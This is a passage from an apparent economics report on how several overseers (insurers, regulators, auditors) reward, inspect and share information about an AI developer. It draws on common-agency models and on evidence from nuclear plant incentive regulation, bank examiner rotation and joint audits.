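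Charges restore the full-information level here too, but they no longer take all of the developer's rent. With the customer's stake at 0.5, the developer keeps 0.34 under Lefebvre and Martimort's formula, compared with nothing when the overseers agreed.

Two regulators can have opposing goals even if neither wants a bad result. In Baron's model of acid rain, the environmental agency represents the Northeast and the utility commission represents consumers in the Midwest. The agency first sets the pollution rule, and the commission then sets the price of electricity. Baron notes that such regulators may have no incentive to cooperate.

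An invented example, simpler than Baron's because everyone knows the costs, shows what a regulator gains by moving first. Cutting pollution by q is worth q to the Northeast and costs the utility q²/2. Electricity is worth 2 to Midwestern consumers beyond its other costs. Regulators who cooperated would choose q = 1, because beyond that point each further cut costs more than it is worth. An agency that moves first and counts only the benefit to the Northeast can demand q = 2. This costs the utility 2, as much as the consumers gain from the electricity, but the commission must allow a price that covers the cost or lose the power station. The total benefit, net of costs, falls from 2.5 under cooperation to 2.

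In the single-task example, the overseer who moved first left all the payment to the other. In this example, the regulator who moves first asks for too much, because the other regulator's constituents pay for it. If only the utility knows how well its options for cutting pollution work, the commission may have to allow a price that covers the worst case, and a utility with better options keeps the difference.

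### Output and safety at American nuclear plants

Nuclear power in the United States is a real example of two overseers with different tasks. State utility commissions decide what many utilities may charge, and they want plants to run cheaply and reliably. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is responsible for safety. According to a paper the NRC had on file in January 1984, eleven states had plans to reward efficient operation. *Incentive Regulation of Nuclear Power Plants by State Regulators* (Martin, Baker and Olson, 1991) reported that by the end of the decade there were 21 programmes in 16 states, covering 60 reactors. Commissions often judged plants by capacity factor, the share of its maximum output that a plant actually produces.

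The sums could be large. Arkansas began its programme in 1980 with a target of about 79 percent. It adjusted this within months to allow for downtime for improvements after Three Mile Island, and the targets in 1990 were about 72 percent. Whenever a reactor stopped for 30 consecutive days other than for refuelling, the utility bore the full cost of replacement fuel. The utility saw little chance of ever earning a reward, and it paid penalties every year from 1980 to 1987, totalling about $130 million. It told Martin and colleagues that it weighed its operating decisions carefully so that the money did not obscure safety concerns. In 1983 the state softened the penalties. The utility still bore the whole replacement cost for the first 30 days of outage in a year but only a tenth of it after that, so a day's delay in restarting cost ten times as much in those first 30 days as it did later.

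The NRC could enforce licence conditions however much the states rewarded output. Martin and colleagues see the danger in decisions the licence doesn't cover, such as whether to shut down now for a repair that could perhaps wait. In this report's terms, the NRC sets a minimum for the safety work it can check, and the reward for output competes for the effort that would go into other safety work.

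Officials had worried about this since the accident at Three Mile Island. In a later action plan, *Task IV.F*, the NRC asked whether better communication with economic regulators would make those regulators more sensitive to safety. The NRC also thought incentive programmes should weigh safety and production equally. The NRC's secretary, Chilk (1990), recorded in *Policy Statement on Economic Performance Incentive Regulation and Associated Monitoring Activities* that the commissioners approved a draft policy in October 1990, and that their chairman thought it unnecessary but agreed to publish it for comment.

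The staff submitted the final version, *Possible Safety Impacts of Economic Performance Incentives*, in May 1991. It does not object to rewarding output itself, because a utility that fixes recurring faults gets more electricity from its plant and has fewer sudden shutdowns, which strain the safety systems. The NRC objected to the sharp thresholds and short measurement periods in some programmes. With a sharp threshold, a plant that narrowly misses its target bears most or all of the cost of replacement power, so an operator near the target has a strong reason to keep the plant running. Over a short period, a maintenance shutdown lowers the plant's score before the benefits arrive. The NRC concluded that short-term measures tend to make safety and economic goals conflict, while long-term measures tend to make them complementary.

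A simple calculation, not the NRC's, shows how much the measurement period matters. A ten-day shutdown lowers a plant's capacity factor by 2.7 percentage points over one year but by only 0.9 points over three. If the programme ignores deviations of up to 2.5 points, a plant that was otherwise on target would be penalised for the shutdown under the one-year measure but not under the three-year one. The NRC suggested a neutral zone like this, a rolling average over three or four years, and letting utilities save credit from good years to offset bad ones. California had gone much further at the Diablo Canyon plant, where a settlement made the owner bear the risk of equipment failures and long outages for 28 years.

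One way to balance the incentives was to reward safety scores as well, as Massachusetts did at the Pilgrim plant from November 1989. Its scheme combined the capacity factor with five performance indicators and the ratings from the NRC's regular safety assessments. The Massachusetts Public Interest Research Group, which helped design the scheme, told the NRC that it had looked for indicators that would encourage timely maintenance and give early warning of problems. New York had proposed a scheme based on the NRC's ratings in 1987 but then withdrew it.

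The NRC opposed such schemes, although it wanted safety to count as much as output. It had designed the ratings to direct its inspectors' attention, and they did not cover everything that mattered. With money at stake, an operator might raise its score quickly without fixing the underlying fault. Martin and colleagues add that inspectors relied on plant staff to report problems that routine inspections might miss, and the NRC feared that staff would say less if a poor rating cost their employer money. The two-task model leaves out this last effect, since one overseer's reward in that model can draw effort away from another's task but can't make the other overseer's information worse.

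There is little evidence on how the output rewards affected safety. The NRC believed their influence was small but, according to Martin and colleagues, had not analysed it in detail. Most utilities told Martin and colleagues that the standards had not appreciably changed how they managed their reactors, though many of the programmes were new. In one case, managers responded by giving preventive maintenance and safe operation higher priority and larger budgets. But NRC staff concluded that financial trouble under one of the programmes would gradually lower the priority of safety. Graniere, Duann and Hegazy (1993) report that prominent electricity analysts suspected that availability targets were leading utilities to postpone scheduled maintenance.

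The replies to the NRC's draft don't settle whether incentive programmes harm safety. Most of the state commissions that commented said that rational programmes did no harm, while many of the utilities wanted the NRC to discourage them. But the commissions had designed the programmes and the utilities paid the penalties, so both had an interest in their answers. The question was still open in the mid-1990s, when Pacific Northwest Laboratory's *Incentive regulation of investor-owned nuclear power plants by public utility regulators* repeated that such programmes could harm safety.

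A stronger incentive than any of these provides better evidence. Around 2001, many utilities sold their reactors to private producers, who earned more when a plant ran more. Catherine Hausman, writing for LSE (2014), reports that safety improved after the sales, as measured by fires, events that could start an accident and serious enforcement actions. She cites Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, who report that output rose by 10 percentage points at the same time. ISHN's *Safety pays in the nuclear industry* reports that the operator Entergy also found safety and output rising together across all American plants in 1997–99. Plants with fewer safety violations ran closer to full capacity and cost less to run, although good management could explain both the safety and the performance.

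These results suggest that output and safety mostly helped each other at nuclear plants, at least over several years and with the NRC enforcing a minimum. They are less informative about the state programmes, many of which judged a plant on a single year. A new owner who expects to run a reactor for decades has more reason to pay for maintenance than a utility one point short of its annual target in December.

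## Free-riding on inspection

Besides waiting for results and rewarding good ones, overseers can spend money to find out what the developer is doing, by auditing it, testing its systems or sending inspectors. A serious fault matters to both the insurer and the regulator, whichever of them finds it, so each has a reason to leave the inspecting to the other.

### One inspection that serves everyone

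Suppose an inspection costs k to the overseer that carries it out and is worth v to each of n overseers, because they all learn the findings. A second inspection finds nothing new, and each overseer decides without knowing what the others will do. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma.

If everyone understands that one particular overseer will inspect, there is no problem. That overseer inspects as long as v is more than k, and the others save their money. Without such an understanding, the natural equilibrium is one in which each overseer inspects with the same probability p. An overseer that inspects nets v − k. One that doesn't inspect gets v unless all the others also stay at home, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The two choices are equally good when:

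(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = k/v

The chance that nobody inspects is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals (k/v)^(n/(n − 1)). The table's figures are for an inspection that costs a fifth of what it is worth to one overseer.

| Number of overseers | Chance that each inspects | Chance that nobody inspects | Average number of inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 1.66 |
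| 10 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 1.64 |

Five overseers carry out more inspections on average than one would, yet 13 percent of the time none of them inspects the developer. More than half the time, at least two inspect, and at least one of them wastes its money. Free-riding and duplication therefore occur together here, but counting inspections would reveal only the duplication. If v is 1, each overseer nets 0.80 however many there are. If five shared the cost of a single inspection, as oil companies do with tankers, each would net 0.96.

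The missed inspections matter little if inspection is meant to deter a developer from cutting corners. For deterrence to work, the loss from being caught must be at least 1.04 times what the developer saves by cutting the corner when there are two overseers, and 1.15 times when there are five. The missed inspections matter more if inspection is meant to find faults that the developer doesn't know about, because five overseers miss these more than three times as often as two do.

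The equilibrium is less believable when the stakes differ. Suppose the inspection still costs 0.2 but is worth 1 to one overseer and 0.4 to another. Both are indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting only if the overseer with less at stake inspects 80 percent of the time and the other inspects 50 percent of the time. It seems more likely that the overseer with more at stake would always inspect, much as overseers with large stakes pay most of the rewards.

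### Monitoring that depends on what the agent reports

Real inspections vary in depth, and inspectors usually look harder when the reported results are bad. Khalil, Martimort and Parigi (2005), in *Monitoring a Common Agent*, study this kind of monitoring in finance. Two financiers fund a project, but only the entrepreneur sees how much profit it makes, and he can keep some of it for himself. Each financier can demand a payment and can also spend money on monitoring, through lawyers or accountants for example, to recover hidden profit. If their monitoring efforts are p₁ and p₂, they recover a fraction

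q = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂

of the profit and divide it equally. The last term is the part of their work that overlaps. The financiers offer the entrepreneur a menu in which a larger payment gets him lighter monitoring.

If the financiers merge, they monitor until the marginal cost of recovering a little more equals (1 − F)/f, where F is the probability that profit is at or below a given level and f is the density of profits at that level. This ratio measures the benefit of deterrence. Heavier monitoring of entrepreneurs who report a profit of 1 discourages those who earned more from reporting 1, so it is more valuable when many entrepreneurs earn more than 1.

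Now suppose the financiers share a monitor and split its cost, but each makes a private deal with the entrepreneur. Khalil and colleagues show that they then monitor too much. Each financier receives only half of what the monitor recovers, which weakens the incentive to monitor, but a second effect exactly offsets this. When one financier gets the entrepreneur to choose heavier monitoring, the entrepreneur owes the other less, because the other's menu is written as if heavier monitoring meant low profit. That leaves more for the first financier to collect. Extra monitoring therefore benefits each financier as much as it would if they had merged, but each pays only half the cost, so they monitor until the marginal cost is 2(1 − F)/f. In equilibrium neither financier is misled about the profit, and both are worse off than if they had merged.

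The result changes when the financiers monitor separately and can't see each other's work. If one monitors more, the entrepreneur also chooses heavier monitoring by the other, but by a smaller amount. Total monitoring therefore rises by less, and so does the benefit from the other financier's smaller demand. Half the recovered profit still goes to the other financier. At high profits this makes monitoring unprofitable, so both financiers stop monitoring and accept a flat payment, as a lender does.

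This example uses invented numbers. Profit is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2, and an effort of p costs a financier p². The table gives the fraction of profit that monitoring recovers.

| Profit | Merged financiers | Shared monitor, separate deals | Separate monitoring, lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 1.25 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 1.50 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0 |
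| 1.75 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Separate monitoring has many equilibria, which lie between the last two columns. Where the financiers end up depends on what they expect of each other. If each expects the other to monitor little, it monitors little too. Khalil and colleagues prove that every symmetric equilibrium involves less monitoring than a shared monitor would provide. They also prove that when (1 − F)/f doesn't fall too fast as profit rises, some equilibria have less monitoring than a merger at every level of profit below the highest. (It falls too fast for that proof in the example.)

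The closest parallel in AI is a developer that knows about faults in its own system and can either report them or wait for someone to find them. Overseers who share an auditor but negotiate separately with such a developer might audit it too heavily. Khalil and colleagues conclude that parties who share a monitor should limit their side deals, and note that a lead manager does this in syndicated loans, where several banks lend together.

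Khalil and colleagues' judgement about how much monitoring is too much doesn't carry over to safety, though. The size of the profit is fixed in their model, so monitoring only affects who gets it, and the three parties together are best off when they spend the least on monitoring. But an inspection that finds a dangerous fault can prevent harm, some of it to people the model leaves out. They also leave out hidden effort, so the model is a better fit for a developer that conceals what it knows than for one that doesn't work hard enough.

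### When overseers share what they know

Sharing findings can help separate overseers avoid duplicating some inspections and skipping others, but it can backfire when they also use the findings to set rewards. In *Information Sharing in Common Agency*, Maier and Ottaviani (2008) study when two principals should share their measures of an agent's performance with each other. They use the earlier model in which the agent dislikes risk and principals can charge the agent as well as pay it.

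Each overseer has its own noisy measure of the developer's effort, with variance σ₁² or σ₂², and the errors in the two measures are unrelated. As before, bᵢ is what overseer i gains from a unit of effort, B is the sum of those gains, c determines the cost of effort and r measures the developer's dislike of risk. If the overseers keep their measures to themselves, the total strength of the incentive is:

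β = b₁/(1 + rcσ₁²) + b₂/(1 + rcσ₂²)

If they share, they can combine the two measures into a better one with variance σ̄² = σ₁²σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²), and the total strength is:

β = B/(1 + 2rcσ̄²)

The second expression is the earlier formula for separate rewards with n = 2. Sharing reduces the noise, but both overseers then reward the same combined measure, and each holds back the whole risk premium on it. When each rewards only its own measure, the two risks are separate, and the overseers hold back the premium on each only once.

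When the overseers' measures are equally accurate, the two effects on effort cancel, because combining the measures halves the variance and free-riding doubles the weight given to that variance. When the accuracy differs, the result depends on which overseer has the greater stake. The next table uses invented numbers, with B, c and r all set to 1 and a variance of 2 for the less informed overseer and 0.5 for the better informed one.

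| Less informed overseer's share of the stake | Effort, private | Effort, shared | Total surplus, private | Total surplus, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.333 | 0.340 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.344 | 0.340 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.319 | 0.340 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.244 | 0.340 |

Sharing helps most when the overseer with the larger stake is less informed, because that overseer has been setting most of the reward. This is probably the case when a regulator has a large stake and an auditor has better access to the developer. Sharing reduces total surplus only when the less informed overseer has a somewhat smaller stake, between about 7 and 33 percent of the total in this example. Even then, the loss is at most 1.4 percent, compared with a gain of 39 percent in the last row. Maier and Ottaviani also describe the range in which sharing does harm as relatively small.

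People outside the model may care more about the developer's effort than about the parties' surplus. By that standard, sharing the better measure does harm more often, because it lowers effort whenever the less informed overseer has less than a third of the stake. In the first row, that overseer has no stake. Once it can see the better measure, it sells insurance to the developer, as the smaller principal did in the earlier example, and so weakens the developer's incentive.

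Sharing in one direction has the same effect on effort and surplus as sharing in both. Maier and Ottaviani also show that overseers will choose the arrangement with the higher surplus on their own if each receives a fixed fraction of that surplus. If overseers set a single joint reward, better information always helps them. In the example, a joint reward using both measures would raise effort to 0.71. Agreeing to pool findings is therefore safer when overseers also agree on rewards.

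### Free-riding, leniency and duplicated cost

Oversight by several bodies can work poorly for reasons other than free-riding. One overseer may judge the same evidence more leniently than another, or they may all work hard and agree, so that the developer pays for the same inspection twice. The table compares what to expect under each explanation when a second overseer starts examining a developer that already has one.

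| | First overseer's effort | Verdicts on the same developer | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Falls | Both may miss more | Rises less than expected |
| Leniency | Unchanged | One is consistently softer | Depends on who is in charge |
| Duplicated cost | Unchanged | Much the same | Rises |

Examiners' effort is the best indicator of free-riding, but researchers can seldom observe it. They usually see verdicts and costs instead, and they can't tell from a lenient verdict whether the examiner was lazy, inexperienced or sympathetic.

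### Examining the same bank in turn

American banks provide the best evidence on whether overseers apply the same standards. A state-chartered bank answers to both its state's banking department and a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Since the mid-1990s, the two supervisors have taken turns examining many of these banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

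Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare how state and federal supervisors rated the same bank. The schedule determines whose turn it is, regardless of the bank's condition. Comparing banks under different supervisors would be misleading, because a bank can choose its charter and one that expects trouble may look for an easy supervisor. In the 2013 draft, which covers examinations from 1996 to 2010, Agarwal and colleagues report that federal examiners made 62 percent of all downgrades and 69 percent of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, partly reversing what federal examiners had done.

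The rating also affected the banks' behavior. While a federal supervisor was in charge, banks reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits. Some began adjusting in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, which suggests that a predictable inspection gives the inspected party time to prepare.

This pattern looks like leniency rather than free-riding, because if both supervisors were free-riding, neither would have to be consistently softer than the other. The differences between states also suggest causes other than free-riding. State supervisors were about 50 percent more lenient, relative to federal ones, when local unemployment was one standard deviation higher, presumably because they worried about local jobs and lending. States that spent more of their budgets on training examiners, and states with more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard.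 Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that state examiners went easy on banks in the hope of working for them later.

Free-riding is a possible explanation for the training result, since a state might spend less on training because it knows that federal examiners will come next year. Agarwal and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they report that leniency was not related to either the number of examiners per bank or the department's budget relative to the assets it supervised. One might have expected a relationship if states were leaving the work to others.

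Before the rotation began, both supervisors examined the bank in every period. Afterwards they took turns, and examinations became more lenient. If the supervisors had been free-riding heavily on each other, examinations should have become stricter, because one supervisor was now clearly responsible for each. Agarwal and colleagues compared the banks with similar national banks and savings institutions for eight quarters before and after the change. Ratings improved relative to the comparison group, while reported bad loans and expenses fell. The stricter federal examiner now came half as often, which evidently outweighed any gain from clearer responsibility.

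The reform made supervision softer but also cheaper. The lower expenses suggest that joint oversight had duplicated some costs, which the reform was meant to reduce. Agarwal and colleagues thought it unlikely that alternating light and thorough examinations was simply an efficient division of labour. If it were, the lighter examiner would have no reason to undo the other's downgrades, or to be most lenient when the local economy was weak and banks most needed close attention.

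Softer supervision had consequences in the financial crisis. In *Supervising Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) used the same rotation to compare otherwise similar banks that happened to have a stricter or more lenient supervisor when the crisis began. The initial supervisor mattered for years, because overstretched supervisors later concentrated on banks they had already identified as troubled.

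Stricter supervision raised a bank's chance of failing by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.4 percent, so supervisors closed some banks that a more lenient supervisor would have let continue. Failing banks under stricter supervision closed about a year sooner, and the FDIC's insurance fund lost about 9 percent less on them relative to their assets. Banks under stricter supervision also paid smaller dividends and lent less, including in types of lending with lower default rates. Correia and colleagues therefore suggest that some temporary leniency can be worthwhile if it supports lending in a crisis, and they don't claim that the strictest supervisor is always best.

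A state supervisor that keeps a weak bank open protects local borrowers, but if the bank fails, a national insurance fund bears the loss. State and national supervisors therefore have different stakes, as do overseers with different tasks. Making each supervisor work harder wouldn't remove this conflict.

Neither study measures how much effort an examiner puts in when another examiner will soon follow. A direct test would compare the hours state examiners spend on a bank when a federal examination is due soon with the hours they spend when it is far off.

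There is recent evidence on duplicated costs from outside banking. In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, Joseph Kalmenovitz, Michelle Lowry and Ekaterina Volkova used the text of the Federal Register, where the American government publishes its rules, to measure how many agencies oversee the same subject. They found that firms facing more fragmented regulation had higher costs and grew more slowly, and they attributed this more to inconsistencies between agencies than to repetition. This burden on firms doesn't rule out free-riding, because several agencies could burden a firm heavily while each relied on the others to find the serious problems.

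### Two auditors and extra guards

In a joint audit, two accounting firms examine the same company and sign one opinion. This is close to the inspection game, because each firm can rely on what the other finds. *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) shows in a theoretical model that when one firm is big and the other small, free-riding can make the evidence less precise than it would be in a single audit.

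Free-riding would have to be fairly severe to have this effect in a simple case. Suppose one auditor working alone finds a given error 80 percent of the time. Two auditors working independently would together find it about as often if each had a 55 percent chance, so each could be almost a third less effective before the error became more likely to be missed than with one auditor. This margin disappears if both auditors use the same methods and overlook the same things, or if they divide up the accounts and neither checks the other's part.

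The evidence is mixed. Denmark stopped requiring joint audits in 2005, and the European Commission later considered requiring them more widely but decided against it after consulting those affected. These decisions show that governments doubted the benefits justified the cost, but not that the auditors were free-riding. Mazars' *Joint audit series, Part 3* concedes that the studies disagree and that many look at only one effect. It cites a 2012 Swedish study led by Zerni, which concluded that voluntary joint audits improved actual and perceived quality. Mazars is an audit firm that promotes joint audits, so its choice of studies may not be neutral. Companies that volunteer to pay for a second auditor are also likely to be more careful than average, so the Swedish result is a poor guide to what a legal requirement would achieve. The same caution applies to AI developers that choose their own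 auditors.

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure. One reason is free-riding, since a guard may be less alert if he expects his colleagues to notice an intruder. Other dangers Sagan describes would remain even if every guard worked hard. Managers who feel better protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid, and any new guard could be an insider who helps a thief. As a hypothetical example, if each guard had a 1 in 500 chance of being an insider, a force of twenty would have about a 4 percent chance of including at least one.

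Sagan identifies possible ways that adding guards could reduce security, but doesn't measure how often they outweigh the benefit of another guard. The insider problem is relevant to AI because a thorough audit may require access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Each additional auditor with that access may find a fault that the others missed, but also adds people who could copy and leak the weights.

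## Merging, matching and brokering the payments

The models suggest several ways to recover the safety effort lost when overseers reward a developer separately, besides letting overseers charge the developer. Overseers can merge their rewards, an outside fund can add to them, or an intermediary can collect the money and set the payments. All of these require information or authority that separate overseers lack.

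### Merging the rewards

Lefebvre and Martimort ask whether a group of principals could gain by signing a binding contract to set their payments jointly, if everyone outside the contract kept paying the same. When the principals want the same result and can only reward the developer, at least one group can always gain, because its members hold back the marginal rent once as a group instead of once each. If the principals can also charge the developer, no group gains from such a contract.

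The contract has to be binding. Lefebvre and Martimort find that no agreement the members would keep without enforcement improves on separate rewards, so a non-binding promise to contribute more is worth little unless the parties will deal with each other again.

Lefebvre and Martimort take the popularity of lobbying coalitions as a sign that the drawbacks of merging are small compared with its benefits. They cite a 1999 study by Hula, in which about four in five of the organisations interviewed about transport, education and civil rights thought coalitions were the best way to be effective in politics. But lobby groups may also join forces to share information or to look more representative, so this is weak evidence about pooled payments.

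A merger of only some overseers can fail because the overseers left out respond to it. The table applies the running example to three overseers, each with a third of the total stake. The calculation is not Lefebvre and Martimort's.

| | Effort | Net gain of the first two, combined | Net gain of the third | Developer's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 0.225 | 0.1125 | 0.056 | 0.028 |
| Two merge, third pays as before | 0.3375 | 0.127 | 0.084 | 0.063 |
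| Two merge, third adjusts | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| All three merge | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1125 |

Before the merger, each overseer pays 0.083. The two that merge would gain if the third kept paying this amount, but their larger reward makes the developer work harder, which raises the marginal rent, and the third overseer responds by cutting its payment. The payments settle when the marginal rent is 0.333, which equals the third overseer's stake, so it pays nothing. The developer is safer, and total surplus rises from 0.197 to 0.25. The third overseer's gain nearly doubles, but the two that would have to sign the merger contract now supply the whole reward and net less than before.

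All three would gain from a full merger, which gives each 0.075 instead of 0.056, but each would rather stay out while the other two merged. A clause that cancels the contract unless all three sign removes this temptation. The threat to cancel is believable here because the other two would do better with no merger than with a partial one.

The clause is less believable with more overseers. Five equal overseers each net 0.025 separately and 0.045 in a full merger. If one refuses to sign, the other four still gain by going ahead, netting 0.036 each, and the one that refused nets 0.072. A group of four isn't stable either, because a member that leaves raises its gain from 0.036 to 0.054. A group of three is stable, because if one member left, the remaining two would do better to dissolve the merger, and the one that left would net 0.025 instead of 0.027. With a group of three, effort is 0.27,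 well above the 0.15 under separate rewards but only 60 percent of the joint level.

A partial merger is more attractive when the overseers outside it already pay nothing, because they can't respond by cutting their payments. With stakes of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, merging the two larger overseers raises their combined net gain from 0.162 to 0.182 and the developer's effort from 0.27 to 0.405. Mergers are therefore most likely between overseers with large stakes, and those with small stakes benefit without contributing.

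A merger also has to stop its members from making private deals with the developer, and Lefebvre and Martimort assume that it can. They concede that members may have to tell each other their preferences, which would let each understate its stake. If the overseers reward competing tasks, a merger can also lower effort, as it did for the insurer and the regulator whose tasks needed the same engineers.

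### Matching what overseers pay

An outside fund can raise effort without any contract between the overseers. Suppose it adds m for every unit they pay, so that the developer receives (1 + m)T after a safe outcome. In the running example, the developer then chooses effort of μ(1 + m)T. Overseer i maximises e(Sᵢ − tᵢ) and takes m as given. A slightly higher payment raises effort at the rate μ(1 + m), but the overseer makes that higher payment in a fraction e of cases. It stops where:

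μ(1 + m)(Sᵢ − tᵢ) = μ(1 + m)T

The match cancels out. Each unit buys more effort, but safe outcomes, in which the overseers have to pay, become more frequent in the same proportion. Adding up the conditions for n paying overseers gives S − T = nT. Their total payment is therefore S/(n + 1), the same as without a fund, and effort is:

e = μS(1 + m)/(n + 1)

This equals the joint level, μS/2, when m = (n − 1)/2, and the full-information level, μS, when m = n. The fund pays mT after each safe outcome, so its average cost is μS²m(1 + m)/(n + 1)².

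| Equal overseers | Effort | Match for each unit paid | Fund's average cost | Overseers' combined net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 (joint level) | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.90 (full information) | 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.45 (joint level) | 2 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.90 (full information) | 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The overseers could finance the smaller match themselves. With two of them, the fund could collect a flat levy of 0.0375 from each, regardless of what that overseer paid the developer. Each would still net 0.1125, compared with 0.10 without the scheme. A levy can't finance the full-information level, because it would take everything the overseers gain. A levy would also have to be compulsory, or each overseer would leave the others to pay.

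If the money comes from taxes instead, whether larger rewards are worthwhile depends on how much economic activity those taxes discourage. For two overseers, moving from separate rewards to the joint level adds 0.0875 to total surplus and requires 0.075 of public money. Moving from there to the full-information level adds another 0.1125 but requires a further 0.525. The second step is worthwhile only if raising a dollar in tax wastes less than about 21 cents.

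With two overseers, a fixed reward from the fund would cost three times as much as the match. The overseers would cut their own payments in response, as they do when the developer has its own interest in safety, and would pay nothing by the time effort reached 0.45. The fund would then pay the entire reward of 0.50, at an average cost of 0.225. The same is true of a fund that divides a fixed pot among the payments it receives.

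Matching doesn't bring back overseers whose small stakes led them to drop out. When three overseers have stakes of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the third pays nothing at any matching rate. The fund then needs a rate of 0.67 to reach the joint level, whereas 0.5 is enough when two overseers hold the whole stake.

Matching does help when overseers have stopped paying because most safe outcomes are due to luck. In the earlier example where the outcome was safe 10 percent of the time without effort, ten equal overseers paid nothing. If a fund doubled whatever they paid, they would start to pay, though effort would reach only 0.07. Matching can also get a programme started when no overseer would fund it alone. For the programme that needed a reward of 0.50, an overseer was willing to pay up to 0.375, so a match of more than one-third of its payment would be enough for it to fund the programme by itself.

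To choose the right match rate, the fund has to know how the developer's costs rise with effort. If cost is proportional to effort raised to the power k, the match rate that reaches the joint level with n overseers is (n − 1)(k − 1)/k. For five overseers, the rate is 1.33 when k is 1.5 and 3 when k is 4.

The most serious practical problem is probably fraud. Suppose the fund matches payments dollar for dollar. An insurer could raise a developer's premium by $1 million and return the money as a discount for a safe year. If nearly every year is safe, this changes almost nothing between the insurer and the developer, but the fund now owes the developer $1 million a year, which the two can share. To prevent this, the fund would have to know what the premium would have been without matching. The value of a certificate or a lighter inspection would be even harder to check, because neither has a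 market price.

### Asking overseers for their stakes

A pool or an intermediary has to decide what share each overseer pays, and the overseers may have no natural way to settle this. *Failure of Equilibrium Selection Methods for Multiple-Principal, Multiple-Agent Problems with Non-Rivalrous Goods* (Wadhwa and Dong, 2020) studies buyers who pay the same people to collect data that all the buyers can use. Each payment combines a fixed sum with a part that depends on results. Wadhwa and Dong prove that there are infinitely many equilibria and that two standard methods of choosing among them don't single one out, so it is uncertain who bears the cost. They conclude that changing the form of the payments is unlikely to help.

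Lefebvre and Martimort's equilibrium is unique because the developer's rent makes it willing to accept any set of rewards. If fixed sums are instead needed to persuade the developer to take part, it cares only about their total, so one buyer can pay less if another pays more. This is also why the fees in the efficient deal with charges were undetermined.

An intermediary could set the shares according to the stakes if the overseers reported them honestly. Alon, Lavi and colleagues (2021) design contracts under which each principal does best by reporting honestly when one agent's action is hidden, in *Incomplete Information VCG Contracts for Common Agency*. VCG stands for Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, the economists who developed the method for auctions and public projects.

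Alon and colleagues first measure how much surplus ordinary contracts can lose. In what they call a first-price contract, each principal names an amount for each outcome and pays it if that outcome occurs. In one of their examples, ten of twelve principals value the same outcome at 1 each, and the agent can produce it at no cost, so the possible surplus is 10. The other two each want a different outcome, and they offer enough to leave the agent with 1 after its costs. If the ten offer nothing, none of them can gain by bidding alone, because it would have to offer more than the outcome is worth to it. The agent then produces an outcome with a surplus of only 1. As the number of principals grows, the surplus in the worst equilibrium can fall to a negligible fraction of what is possible.

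Even the best equilibrium can achieve only about half the possible surplus when the agent has many actions to choose from. Alon and colleagues prove this with an example that has a single principal, so the loss comes from the agent's rent and a merger wouldn't reduce it. Both examples are extreme by design and are little help in estimating a typical loss.

A VCG contract sets each overseer's average payment at:

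hᵢ − (the other overseers' gross benefit − the developer's cost)

The term hᵢ can depend on what the others report but not on overseer i's own report. Overseer i's benefit minus its payment equals the total surplus minus hᵢ. It therefore does best when effort maximises the total surplus, and it achieves this by reporting its true stake, whatever the others report. Alon and colleagues also prove that no other kind of contract can guarantee both honest reports and the surplus-maximising action, provided the range of possible values has no gaps.

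The standard version sets hᵢ to the surplus possible without overseer i. In the running example, with two overseers who each have 0.5 at stake, hᵢ is 0.1125. Each overseer passes its whole stake on to the developer after a safe outcome and charges the developer a fee of 0.3375 whatever the outcome, so the overseer nets 0.3375. Understating its stake as 0.3 would reduce that to 0.32. The developer's effort is at the full-information level of 0.90. But the total surplus is only 0.45 and the overseers together net 0.675, so the developer would lose 0.225 on average and refuse the deal.

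Alon and colleagues prove that in some situations, even with one principal, no VCG contract can both spare the agent all charges and leave every principal willing to take part. The running example is such a situation. If the agent is charged nothing, full-information effort requires the overseers to hand over their entire stakes. But any overseer whose stake might have been smaller must keep something, since otherwise it could claim the smaller stake and pay less. Letting one principal take money out of another's payment doesn't help either.

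If the intermediary already knows the stakes, both conditions can always be met. For private stakes, Alon and colleagues provide an algorithm that quickly determines whether a suitable contract exists and, if so, computes the payments. Such a contract exists whenever each principal's value for any outcome lies in a known range whose top is at most twice its bottom. This might fit customers who benefit a good deal from the developer's product even in a bad year, but it doesn't fit an overseer that gains only if the year is safe.

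They also describe a version that never charges the agent and estimates each principal's value from the reports of similar principals. Insurers that sell similar cover might be alike enough for this, but a regulator and an auditor probably aren't.

In all these contracts, only the stakes are private, so the intermediary must know every action open to the developer, what each action costs, and how it changes the odds of each outcome.

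### A broker for several principals and agents

Safety can also depend on several agents, such as a developer, its cloud provider and its contractors. In *BROCADE*, Shi and colleagues place a broker between the principals and the agents. If the project succeeds, the principals pay the broker and the broker pays the agents. With five principals and four agents, this means setting nine payments instead of twenty. Shi and colleagues prove that the same results are possible with a broker that pays out exactly what it collects as with direct payments.

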